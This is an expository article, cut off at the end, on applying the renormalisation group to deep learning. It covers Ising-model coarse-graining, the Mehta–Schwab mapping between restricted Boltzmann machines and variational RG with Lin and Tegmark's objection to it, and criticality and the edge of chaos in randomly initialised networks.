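# The renormalisation group in deep learning: coarse-graining, scale invariance and the boundary between memorising and generalising

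## What the renormalisation group does, and what a network would need for it to apply

The renormalisation group (RG) is a method from theoretical physics for describing a system after averaging away its fine detail. It replaces a description in terms of many small parts with one in terms of fewer, larger parts, adjusts the units so that the two are comparable, then repeats the process. Leo Kadanoff, Michael Fisher and above all Kenneth Wilson developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to explain phase transitions, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. The word "group" is a misnomer, because every operation in a mathematical group has an inverse and the averaging cannot be undone.

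Since 2014 physicists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several ways of applying the renormalisation group (RG) to neural networks. The method is attractive because a network has an enormous number of weights, few of which seem to matter individually, and because its error often falls as a power of the number of training examples, which is the kind of regularity that RG explains in physics. But an RG calculation needs a probability distribution, a notion of scale and a rule for changing units, and it is not obvious that a network provides them.

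### Spins, Z and the free energy

Tong's lecture notes for Cambridge graduate students, *Statistical Field Theory* (2017), teach the subject mostly through the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a lattice carries a spin, a variable that is either +1 or −1. Every pair of neighbouring spins s and s′ contributes −J s s′ to the energy, so with J positive the energy is lower when neighbours agree. An external magnetic field adds a term that favours one direction. A spin model is any system of two-valued units with a formula for their energy E.

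At temperature T the spins fluctuate among arrangements. The Boltzmann distribution gives an arrangement with energy E the probability e^(−E/T)/Z. The partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all arrangements, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Low-energy arrangements are more likely, and raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Without an external field, the probabilities depend only on the coupling K = J/T.

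With two spins, the two arrangements in which they agree each have weight e^K, and the two in which they disagree each have weight e^(−K), so Z = 2e^K + 2e^(−K). At K = 1, Z is 6.17 and the spins agree with probability 0.88. The free energy is −T log Z, and its slopes give averages. For example, the slope of log Z with respect to K is tanh K, which is the average of the product s s′. At K = 1 this is 0.76, or 0.88 minus 0.12. Every equilibrium property of the system can be calculated from Z in this way, but for N spins the sum has 2^N terms.

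### One step on a chain of spins

An RG step does part of that sum at a time. It first integrates out some of the variables, which means summing Z over all their values and leaving the other variables alone. Only the effect of the removed variables on the others remains. The step then rescales to restore the original range of scales.

A line of spins, each coupled to its two neighbours, is the easiest case, and it happens to be exact. Take one spin s with neighbours a and b. It enters Z only through the factor e^(K s(a+b)). Summing over s = +1 and s = −1 gives 2 cosh 2K when a and b agree, and 2 when they disagree (cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x)). One can write both results as a constant times e^(K′ab), which is just what a direct coupling K′ between a and b would produce. Dividing one case by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or equivalently

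tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Doing this to every second spin leaves a chain with half as many spins and coupling K′. The constant accounts for the removed spins' contribution to the free energy. We then rescale by measuring distance in units of the new spacing, which is twice the old one, so the new chain has the same form as the original with K′ in place of K. *Low Dimensional Ising Systems* (1975) lists this chain as the simplest model with a closed-form RG.

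Starting from a coupling of 1:

| Steps taken | Original spacings between survivors | Coupling K | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The correlation length is the distance over which the tendency of two spins to agree falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. Each coarse-graining step doubles the unit of length but leaves the physical distance unchanged, so the correlation length measured in that unit halves.

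Physicists call the movement of K a flow, and a value that a step leaves unchanged a fixed point. The chain has fixed points at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and at infinite K, where they are perfectly aligned. *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, shows that a large but finite K drops by about 0.35 per step, so every finite coupling flows to zero. The chain is therefore always disordered at large enough scales, and it has no phase transition at any temperature above zero.

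### Two dimensions, where something happens

On a square lattice, the spins to remove can be every second one, in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours, and summing over it couples all four to one another, including diagonal pairs and a term with four spins at once. A second step produces more such terms, so the calculation no longer closes on a fixed set of couplings. A crude approximation drops the four-spin term and combines the others into a single nearest-neighbour coupling K, which gives the rule K′ = (3/8) ln cosh 4K that Nasser (2013) uses in his course notes. Repeating this rule takes a coupling of 0.45 to 0.43, 0.39, 0.34 and on towards zero, while a coupling of 0.55 goes to 0.57, 0.60, 0.64 and on towards infinity. The rule has a fixed point between them, at about 0.507, and couplings on either side move away from it.

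That is the critical point, the boundary between a magnet that orders and one that does not. The crude rule gives a critical temperature of 1.97 J, whereas the exact value is 2.27 J.

Coarse-graining divides the correlation length by the scale factor. At a fixed point this must leave the length unchanged, so it is either zero or infinite. At the critical point it is infinite. Fluctuations then occur at every size and the system is scale invariant, meaning it looks statistically the same at every magnification. Correlations fall off with distance as a power law, since any other function would need a particular length to set its scale.

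By Nasser's calculation, a small deviation from the critical point at 0.507 grows by a factor of 1.449 per step, while the spacing between surviving spins grows by √2. A magnet that starts a small distance t from criticality therefore needs ln(1/t)/ln 1.449 steps before it looks clearly ordered or disordered. Its correlation length is √2 raised to that number, which equals t to the power −0.93. The power with which a quantity diverges or vanishes at a critical point is called a critical exponent. The exact value of this one is −1, so the crude rule is somewhat more accurate for the exponent than for the temperature.

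A change to the description is relevant if it grows under repeated steps, as this one does, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it keeps its size to first order. For the magnet, temperature and external field are relevant, and nearly everything else one could add to the energy is irrelevant. A weak diagonal coupling, for example, shifts the critical temperature, but its other effects fade as one zooms out. This is why systems that differ in detail flow to the same fixed point and share its exponents, a property called universality. Tong's example is the heat capacity of a fluid at its critical temperature, which diverges with an exponent of about 0.110 in every gas and in a certain class of magnets.

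The chain's surviving spins are still ±1, so only distances need rescaling. When the coarse variables are averages, or when the starting point is a continuous field, the size of the variables also changes and needs its own rescaling factor. *The Renormalisation Group*, the third chapter of Tong's notes, removes short waves instead of individual spins and fixes this factor by requiring one chosen term in the free energy to keep its coefficient. A coupling that shrinks under one choice of term can grow under another.

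### What a network would have to supply

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, usually arranged in layers, with hidden units in the layers between input and output. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Test error is the error on examples not used in training. A network has generalised if it does well on new examples, and has memorised its training examples if it fits them but does no better than chance on new ones.

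That paragraph doesn't mention Z, distance or units, so anyone who applies RG to a network has to say where they come from. Every proposal has to specify which variables a step removes, what counts as scale, whether there is a rescaling step, and what the theory predicts that could turn out to be wrong.

Integrating out requires a probability distribution, but a trained network is a single setting of its weights, so the distribution must come from elsewhere. Some theories use the randomness of the weights before training, some the variation in the data, and some the noise in the training process. These choices give different partition functions Z, and a result about one need not hold for another.

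Scale is harder to define for a network because hidden units, unlike spins, have no neighbours. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, write that the field has no precise notion of scale in data or models, "let alone a canonical" one. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, list candidates, including the length of text a language model takes into account and the strength of the independent patterns into which a very wide network's functions decompose. They exclude the network's width and learning rate, which in their view select a regime but give no direction along which to coarse-grain. They also ask for locality, meaning that each variable interacts mainly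 with those near it, and warn that a badly chosen scale can leave a coarse description in which everything interacts with everything.

Many proposals leave out rescaling. In the lecture slides *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) distinguishes "decimation-only" schemes, which only remove variables, from the full procedure. Removing variables can still produce a correct and simpler description. But without rescaling, the descriptions before and after cover different ranges of scale, so their couplings can't be meaningfully compared to see which have grown or shrunk, and "relevant" and "fixed point" lose their usual meaning. Greenspan and colleagues point to a further difficulty: the units of a physical quantity determine how it rescales, but everything in a network is a pure number, and the principle that should replace units is not yet known.

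The standard for predictions in physics is to calculate an exponent and then measure it. A power law alone is weaker evidence than people sometimes assume, since many processes unrelated to a fixed point also produce one.

### The questions applied to one case

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, loosely answer all four questions and show how much the answers matter. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs as training examples. Such a network memorises early and generalises abruptly later, a delay researchers call grokking. All 30 runs reached 99% accuracy on the unseen pairs after 170 to 182 passes through the training data.

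Their variable for each hidden unit is the squared size of its weights. The coupling between two units is how much changing both sizes together affects the training error, beyond the effect of changing each alone. To define distance between units, they arranged the 500 units on a line with strongly coupled units close together. They then merged neighbours in pairs and compared the average couplings before and after for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Two independent deviations grew, by factors of 1.57 and 1.62 per step. They derived five critical exponents from these factors, and estimates taken directly from the training runs came within 1.2 to 9.7% of the derived values.

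Unlike a loose analogy, this comparison could have failed, but it is still much weaker than its physical counterpart. The line of units is barely local. The closest 2.5% of pairs have couplings only 2.1 times as strong as those of the most distant 2.5%, so merging neighbours does not clearly remove short-range detail. Growth is measured around the moment when test accuracy climbs fastest, not around a point found by looking for couplings that a renormalisation step leaves unchanged. The direct estimates of different exponents also come from different stretches of training.

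The rescaling worries me most because they represent a merged pair by the mean of its two variables. If they had used the sum, every merged coupling would be a quarter as large, the growth factors would be about 0.39 and 0.40, and both deviations would shrink. The relevance of the two directions and all five exponents therefore depend on this choice of convention.

### Where researchers have applied it

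Proposals differ mainly in what they coarse-grain. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014), which began this work, identified the hidden units of a simple generative network with Kadanoff's coarse-grained spins. Greenspan and colleagues coarse-grain data, and their clearest example is the diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into images in small steps, with the noise level as the scale. A theory called SETOL applies a single RG step to the weight matrix of one trained layer. Peraza Coppola and colleagues coarse-grain learned functions by integrating out the patterns that a very wide network has too few examples to learn, and they include a rescaling. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) applies the idea to depth, treating the passage of a signal from layer to layer as a flow. Related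 work examines whether the boundary between memorising and generalising is itself a critical point in models that physicists study with the tools of spin glasses, which are systems of two-valued units with random, conflicting couplings.

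## The mapping between hidden units and coarse-grained spins

Mehta and Schwab chose a network that already has a partition function. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, with connections only between the two groups. Like a magnet, it has an energy function, and training adjusts that function until the visible units, left to fluctuate, resemble the data. RBMs can be stacked into a deep network, with the hidden units of one serving as the visible units of the next. Mehta and Schwab argued that each layer performs one step of a renormalisation procedure that Kadanoff devised in the 1970s.

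### Kadanoff's procedure

Removing every second spin from a square lattice produces an ever longer list of couplings, so physicists have to approximate. Kadanoff's approach adds spins before it removes any. Write v for an arrangement of the original spins and H(v) for its energy, with the temperature set to one, so that v has probability e^(−H(v))/Z. Then introduce a smaller number of new spins h, and couple the two sets through a function T(v,h). Summing over the old spins leaves an energy H′ for the new ones:

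e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

The physicist can choose T freely as long as it obeys the trace condition:

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every arrangement v.

Under this condition e^(T(v,h)) is the probability of h given v, so T is a rule for setting the new spins given the old ones. One such rule is a majority vote, which divides the lattice into blocks and gives each new spin the majority value in its block. Because the probabilities sum to 1, summing the first equation over h gives the original Z, so the old and new systems have the same free energy.

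Efrati, Wang and colleagues, including Kadanoff (2013), stress in their review *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* that the new spins are the same kind of variable as the old ones, but on a lattice with wider spacing. A physicist can therefore read new couplings off H′ and compare them with the old. The sum over v is usually too hard to do exactly, so Kadanoff replaced it with an approximation that gives a lower bound on the free energy, and tuned the parameters in T to make the bound as tight as possible. This is why the method is called variational RG.

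### The choice of T

The energy of an RBM, with signs chosen so that a positive weight favours agreement, is

E(v,h) = −Σ_ij w_ij v_i h_j − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_i c_i v_i.

The weights w link visible to hidden units, and the biases b and c push individual units towards +1 or −1. A joint arrangement has probability e^(−E(v,h)) divided by the RBM's own partition function. Summing e^(−E(v,h)) over h gives e^(−H_RBM(v)), the unnormalised probability of each visible arrangement. Summing over v instead defines the effective energy of the hidden units in the same way.

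Training brings the network's distribution p(v) closer to the data distribution P(v) by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_v P(v) log(P(v)/p(v)). This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Mehta and Schwab connect the two constructions with one definition:

T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h).

Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula for H′ cancels H(v) and leaves e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)). The right-hand side defines the effective energy of the RBM's hidden units, so Kadanoff's coarse-grained spins and the hidden units have the same energy function.

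Whether the step is exact depends on the trace condition. With this T,

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = e^(H(v)) Σ_h e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(H(v) − H_RBM(v)).

The sum equals one for every v only if H_RBM(v) = H(v) for every v, so the RBM must reproduce the data distribution perfectly. In that case e^T is the RBM's own conditional probability p(h|v). If the RBM is imperfect, e^T is p(h|v) multiplied by an error factor that varies with v, so it is no longer a probability.

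Chung and Kao (2020) point out in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* that the converse needs a small correction. Energies that differ by a constant give the same distribution, so a perfect RBM guarantees only that the sum has the same value for every v. Adding the right constant to E makes that value one.

### Two spins and one hidden unit

Two visible spins with coupling 1 have H = −v₁v₂ and agree with probability 0.88. Suppose one hidden unit is connected to both with weight w, and there are no biases. Summing over h = ±1 gives 2 cosh 2w when the visible spins agree and 2 when they disagree. The ratio of these must be e² to match the data, so cosh 2w ≈ 7.39 and w ≈ 1.344.

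| Visible pair | Weight in the data, e^(v₁v₂) | Weight in the RBM, summed over h | Ratio | Probability that h = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 2.72 | 14.78 | 5.44 | 0.995 |
| + − or − + | 0.37 | 2.00 | 5.44 | 0.5 |
| − − | 2.72 | 14.78 | 5.44 | 0.005 |

The ratio is the same in every row, so the RBM reproduces the distribution exactly. Adding log 5.44 = 1.69 to E satisfies the trace condition. The hidden unit almost always copies the pair when the two spins agree and takes either value with equal probability when they differ, so it acts as a slightly noisy majority vote. This resembles a block spin, which helps explain the analogy's appeal.

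### The same chain, two perfect networks

The example extends to a long chain with coupling 1 between neighbours. Each link has one such hidden unit, joined to the two spins at its ends with weight 1.344. This RBM also reproduces the chain exactly, because each hidden unit supplies one coupling. Summing over the visible spins gives the energy of the hidden units. Each visible spin is joined to two hidden units with weight 1.344, so by the same arithmetic it gives them a coupling of 1.

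The hidden units therefore form another chain with the same coupling and spacing as the visible one. Every further layer built the same way would also have coupling 1. The mapping is exact at every layer, but no coarse-graining has taken place.

A different perfect RBM for the same chain uses half as many hidden units. Each hidden unit is tied to one of the even-numbered spins with a very large weight, so that it copies that spin, and to that spin's two neighbours with weight 1. Summing over the hidden units recovers the original chain, with an error that vanishes as the large weight grows. A weight of 5 brings the error for each hidden unit below 0.3%. Summing over the visible spins leaves a hidden chain with coupling 0.66. This is the ordinary RG step for the chain, and further layers built the same way repeat it.

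Mehta and Schwab's one-dimensional example is close to this second network but leaves out the large weights. As they acknowledge, it therefore contains no information about half of the visible spins. It reproduces the correlations among the other half but does not satisfy the trace condition for the whole chain.

On a closed ring of spins, both networks fit into an RBM with one hidden unit per visible spin, if the second leaves half of its hidden units disconnected. The divergence that training minimises is then zero for the first and can be made arbitrarily small for the second, so the objective does not favour the network that performs the RG step over the one that leaves the coupling unchanged.

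### What the identity leaves open

H(v) cancels from the derivation whatever the weights are, so the two hidden energies are equal even in an untrained RBM with random weights. Mehta and Schwab note that this equality doesn't depend on the form of E either, and holds for any Boltzmann machine, including those with connections within a layer. Because the equality holds so generally, it can't explain why training succeeds.

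The formula also contains no distances, so a hidden unit may connect to every visible unit, whereas a block spin summarises a neighbourhood. Mehta and Schwab did find local blocks when they trained a stack of RBMs on samples of the two-dimensional Ising model, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. However, the mapping did not predict this result, which comes from one network and one kind of data.

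The mapping also lacks rescaling, so it is at best what Ringel calls a decimation-only scheme. *Logical Reasoning for Revealing the Critical Temperature through Deep Learning* (2019) adds that RG applies the same transformation at every step, while training gives each layer its own weights. Without a repeated transformation, it is unclear what a fixed point of the stack of layers would be, and RG derives its critical exponents from fixed points.

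Kadanoff's procedure uses fewer new spins than old ones, but the derivation does not rely on this, and Mehta and Schwab remark that hidden layers larger than the visible layer are common. They also note that an RBM with a restricted number of hidden units cannot match an arbitrary distribution exactly. A small hidden layer compresses the data, but for most distributions the step is exact only if the hidden layer is very large. The Ising chain is an exception because its couplings are so simple.

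### The objection and the reply

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016; published in 2017 with Rolnick as a co-author), Lin and Tegmark offered a different explanation of deep learning and disputed the link with RG. They argued that networks can manage with few parameters because the functions that interest us are a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible functions. Data from the physical world tend to have local interactions, symmetries and energies that are low-order polynomials.

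Lin and Tegmark's technical objection was that a transformation can preserve the free energy, which is a single number, while getting the distribution wrong. The 2014 paper said that Kadanoff's method picks its parameters by minimising the difference in free energy between the visible and hidden systems, and it presented zero difference as equivalent to the trace condition. In Lin and Tegmark's counterexample, the hidden units have the same energy function H as the data, the visible units' energy has an extra term D(v), and a constant keeps the total Z unchanged.

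For two spins with H = −v₁v₂ and D = 2v₁v₂, the visible energy becomes +v₁v₂. The total Z is still 6.17, but the visible spins now agree with probability 0.12 instead of 0.88.

Schwab and Mehta replied within weeks in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016). They agreed that preserving the free energy is "entirely insufficient" and wrote that they had never claimed otherwise. They quoted a 1976 paper in which Kadanoff and his collaborators had already warned that physicists mostly want the derivatives of the free energy, and that a good approximation to a quantity can have poor derivatives. Variational RG relies on the trace condition, which implies equal free energies but does not follow from them. The "if and only if" in the 2014 paper was a typo. Lin and Tegmark's example violates the trace condition because it needs D to vary with v. In the two-spin case,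 the sum that should be one is 0.14 when the spins agree and 7.39 when they disagree.

Schwab and Mehta are right on this point, although their original wording was easy to misread. But if the trace condition is what makes a transformation an RG step, then the mapping yields a true RG step only for an RBM that reproduces its data perfectly. For any other RBM, T fails the condition, as Lin and Tegmark's example does, though usually by less.

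Lin and Tegmark answered in an appendix to their September 2016 draft that the trace condition is too weak, illustrating the point with pictures of cats and dogs. Suppose each of M hidden spins ignores the data and takes its value from a fair coin toss. Then e^T is 1/2^M for every v and h, and the sum over h is one, so the trace condition holds even though the hidden spins carry no information about the data. Physicists avoid such rules by designing the blocks to keep the large-scale behaviour.

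Lin and Tegmark's broader objection, which I think is the more important one, is that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, in which a network looks for patterns without being told which ones matter. They see RG as closer to supervised learning, because the physicist specifies the features of interest in advance. Their example is predicting whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid. This requires little more than the liquid's temperature, rather than the positions and momenta of some 10²³ particles, but only because the question concerns large-scale behaviour.

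They do allow a place for RG in classification. In a toy model, each class of images has an energy built from terms with coefficients y₀, y₁, y₂, …, where higher terms involve finer spatial detail. Averaging over blocks b pixels wide multiplies y_i by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, each step cuts y₂ to a quarter and y₃ to a sixteenth, so a classifier that works from the coarse image can ignore all but the first few terms. This is RG in the full sense, with a scale, a rescaling and irrelevant terms. It works because the classes were chosen to differ at large scales, whereas large-scale averages like these do not usually determine whether an object is a cat.

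Mehta and Schwab had accepted part of this in 2014. They wrote that in a supervised setting the task determines what is relevant, and they limited their claim to unsupervised training. It is still disputed whether matching the data distribution singles out the right features without a supervised task. The two perfect networks for the Ising chain suggest that it does not. Lin and Tegmark also call it a matter of semantics whether a procedure counts as renormalisation, and say the test is whether ideas such as fixed points give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

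### What later authors accept

Physicists who adopted the mapping early generally accepted it in full. *Holography as deep learning* (2017) concludes that a deep neural network "can be exactly mapped to RG", and a review, *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020), calls the result very rigorous. The correction about free energy spread less widely than the claim. *Quantum fields as deep learning* (2017) still describes an exact step as one that leaves the free energy unchanged, and *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021) still describes the parameters as minimising the difference in free energy.

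Chung and Kao give the most careful assessment. They accept the identity, so the renormalised energy describes the hidden units, but they deny that this makes RBM training a proper RG, because in general no choice of weights satisfies the trace condition. They also spell out a difference that Mehta and Schwab mentioned only briefly. In Kadanoff's method, every permitted T satisfies the trace condition, so the parameters can be used to improve an estimate of the free energy. RBM training uses all the parameters to try to satisfy the condition, leaving none to improve the estimate. The word "variational" refers to a different approximation in each field.

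Chung and Kao satisfy the trace condition by using the RBM's conditional probability p(h|v) as the RG rule, since it sums to one over h for any weights. The new energy then describes the hidden units when real data set the visible ones, whereas Mehta and Schwab's describes the hidden units when the network runs freely. The two agree only if the RBM reproduces the data distribution exactly. Chung and Kao note that their approach makes every setting of the weights a valid RG rule, and that RG theory gives no basis for choosing among them. They choose the weights by ordinary RBM training and recover the known exponents of the Ising model.

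*Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Koch-Janusz and Ringel do not think training an RBM to match its data performs RG, and that they select coarse variables by mutual information instead. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) takes the same approach and keeps the RBM only as a convenient formula for the coarse-graining rule. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019), De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng compared a trained RBM with a real RG step and found similarities but also important differences. *A Deep Dive into the Connections* (2023) is more favourable, calling the mapping for the one-dimensional Ising model promising and the similarities to RG in two dimensions compelling.

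Recent work on supervised networks mostly uses other approaches. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes up Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's main argument, that the useful functions are a tiny fraction of all functions, and examines how networks find them. The procedures of Peraza Coppola and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues do not start from the identity between T and E.

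The mapping doesn't carry over easily to ordinary classifiers because it needs a joint probability for inputs and hidden units, and in a classifier the input fixes the hidden values completely. One could follow Chung and Kao and treat the layer as a rule that gives probability one to the computed values and zero to all others. The trace condition would then hold for every layer, trained or untrained, so we could not use it to infer anything about what the network had learned.

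## Depth as a flow in untrained networks

The mapping between hidden units and coarse-grained spins needs a network with its own energy function, which ordinary classifiers lack. But before training, any network's weights are random, so its signals are random too, and one can calculate how their distribution changes from layer to layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida and based on research with Boris Hanin, treats each layer as one step of an RG flow. The same step repeats because the weights in every layer come from the same distribution, which is not true of trained layers.

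### The variance of the signals

In a fully connected network, each unit multiplies the outputs of all n units in the previous layer by its weights and adds them up, sometimes with a constant called a bias. It then passes this sum, the signal z, through a fixed activation function φ. Suppose the weights have mean zero and variance C/n, and the biases have variance B. In a very wide network z is a sum of many small independent terms, so it follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. Only its variance q can change with depth:

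q_next = C × (average of φ(z)² when z has variance q) + B.

If φ leaves the signal unchanged and there are no biases, each layer multiplies q by C. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero. This halves the average square, so without biases each layer multiplies q by C/2.

| C | Factor per layer | Variance after 50 layers, relative to the start |
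|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 |

The flow always has fixed points at zero and infinity. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls them trivial because the variance approaches them exponentially fast and the signal loses the input's structure on the way. At C = 2, every variance is a fixed point and the input's structure survives to any depth. Setting C to such a value is called critical initialisation.

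Practitioners already used this value. C = 2 is He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, and C = 1 is LeCun initialisation, which suits activation functions that leave small signals unchanged. The software library PyTorch defaults to C = 1/3. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, trained 32-layer networks from that default on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks scored 11.35%, the same as always answering "1".

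In a ReLU network, C acts as a rescaling factor. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so without biases, changing C from 2 to 2.2 multiplies the output of a 50-layer network by 10.8 and leaves the function otherwise the same. A physicist could remove that factor by changing units. The factor still matters in practice, because training algorithms use fixed step sizes and computers have limited precision, but it does not separate two kinds of network the way a critical temperature separates two phases of a magnet.

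### Two inputs and the edge of chaos

The tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1, does produce two kinds of network, ordered and chaotic. Large signals saturate, so the variance usually settles at a finite fixed point, and the interesting question is how the network transforms two different inputs. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found the transition between order and chaos in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

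If two inputs are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the squared distance between their signals by

χ = C × (average of φ′(z)²),

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. When χ is below 1 the distance shrinks, and a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. When χ is above 1 the distance grows, and nearby inputs end up far apart. In RG terms, a small difference between inputs is irrelevant in the first case and relevant in the second. The boundary, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos, where the difference is marginal.

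Away from the edge, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially with depth, on a scale that acts as a correlation length. At the edge, this length diverges and the approach follows a power law. If ε is one minus the correlation and ε₀ is its initial value, Caesar gives ε after ℓ layers as ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ), where κ depends on the curvature of φ. For 32 layers, Caesar recommends a setting with κ of about 0.06. By this formula, pairs of inputs that start with ε of 1 and 0.1 end with 0.33 and 0.08, so a tenfold difference in ε shrinks to fourfold.

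Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, tested the practical consequence by training tanh networks of many depths on MNIST. With B = 0.05, the edge lies at C ≈ 1.76, and the maximum depth at which networks trained successfully peaked near that value. It did not follow the correlation length itself, and they suspect finite width is the reason. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, extended the analysis to transformers and matched its predictions to measurements in untrained deep vision transformers.

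*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* also groups activation functions into universality classes by their behaviour at criticality. Tanh and sine share a class, ReLU belongs to another, and sigmoid has no critical setting.

### Finite width and a coupling that runs

In an infinitely wide network, the signals of different units in a layer are independent. In a real network they are dependent, because all the units receive the same outputs from the previous layer. If those outputs happen to be large in a particular network, all the units tend to have large signals.

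This effect has an exact formula when φ leaves the signal unchanged and C = 1. The covariance between the squared signals of two units in layer ℓ, divided by the square of their variance, is

(1 + 2/n)^(ℓ−1) − 1, or roughly 2(ℓ−1)/n when the depth is much smaller than the width.

In layer 50, this correlation is 0.10 for a network 1,000 units wide and 1.64 for one 100 units wide. Physicists would describe such a correlation as an interaction, a term in the energy that multiplies four signals together. The strength of an interaction is called its coupling, and a coupling that changes with scale is said to run. The network's coupling runs with depth, just as the electron's effective charge runs with the distance at which it is measured. At criticality, the network's coupling depends almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width.

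*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes infinite width as a generically unstable fixed point of this flow. The coupling grows slowly, because each layer adds about 2/n to it rather than multiplying it by a large factor. In ReLU networks each layer adds about 5/n, according to *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026). *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) also reports linear growth with depth over width for ReLU networks at criticality, and much faster growth away from it. Recurrent networks, which reuse one weight matrix at every step, deviate from infinite-width behaviour sooner. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites work in which the deviations build up after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width.

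Interactions between units are useful up to a point. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* argues that infinitely wide networks cannot learn new internal representations of their data, because their units do not interact. When the depth becomes comparable to the width, however, signals explode in some random draws of the weights and vanish in others. The book therefore predicts an optimal ratio of depth to width.

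Such wide variation between networks also makes averages misleading. Caesar gives the example of a quantity that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average stays the same, but in most networks it falls by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. For a ReLU network 64 units wide at C = 2, Caesar's formulas imply that the typical squared signal falls by 3.8% per layer, to 2.4% of its starting value after 96 layers, while the average over networks stays constant. Preserving the typical signal requires C = 2.08.

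This settled a disagreement between earlier field theory calculations, which averaged over networks and found no shift in the critical point, and simulations of single networks, which found one. For tanh networks of width n with B = 0.05, Caesar's shift in C is about 8/n. At width 64 this gives 0.12, and the measured value is 0.14.

The correction made little difference to training. Caesar trained 100 networks of width 64 for each initialisation rule, without the normalisation layers or skip connections that most practical deep networks use. ReLU networks with C = 2 reached 91% accuracy on MNIST at 32 layers and 49% at 96 layers, and raising C to preserve the typical signal barely changed either figure. At 96 layers, tanh networks reached 89% on the ordinary edge of chaos and 90% on the corrected edge, a difference within the error, while LeCun initialisation gave 71%. Being near the edge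 and keeping the depth-to-width ratio low both mattered far more than the correction.

Caesar also derives exponents for the corrected edge, where the logarithm of the distance between two inputs performs a random walk with no drift. The probability that the distance stays above its starting value for at least k layers therefore falls as k^(−1/2). These episodes, called avalanches, have durations and total sizes that follow power-law distributions with exponents 3/2 and 4/3. Caesar identifies these with the class of behaviour measured in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), which collected about four million avalanches from untrained networks. The calculated exponents agree with the measured ones, but any random walk without drift gives the same exponents, so the agreement is not evidence for an RG fixed point.

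### What a layer removes

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* makes an explicit comparison with physics. Roberts and Yaida start with the joint distribution of the signals in all layers and integrate out the first layer, then the second, and so on until only the output remains, much as a physicist integrates out the short waves of a field band by band. They call this "representation group flow" so that it shares its initials with the renormalisation group.

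Integrating out a layer is a true integration, as in the renormalisation group, and it produces a description whose couplings change at each step. The weak point of the analogy is the choice of variables. In the renormalisation group, the variables that remain after a step, such as the long waves of a field or the surviving spins of an Ising chain, were part of the original system. The signals in layer 2 are new variables calculated from layer 1, and there are usually about as many of them. Each step therefore discards a whole layer rather than just its fine detail. A fully connected layer has no distinction between fine and coarse detail, because its units have no neighbours.

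The critical point also means something different in a network than in a magnet. A magnet's coupling K changes at every renormalisation step, but a network's C is the same in every layer, and only the signal statistics change from layer to layer. Changing C changes the rule applied at each step, whereas changing a magnet's temperature changes the starting value of K and leaves the rule fixed.

Erdmenger and colleagues add that the formal analogy, like Mehta and Schwab's identity, holds too generally to explain how deep networks learn.

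### Relative entropy along depth

Erdmenger and colleagues chose relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because they could calculate it in both systems. They used it to measure how far the distribution after each step had moved from the original.

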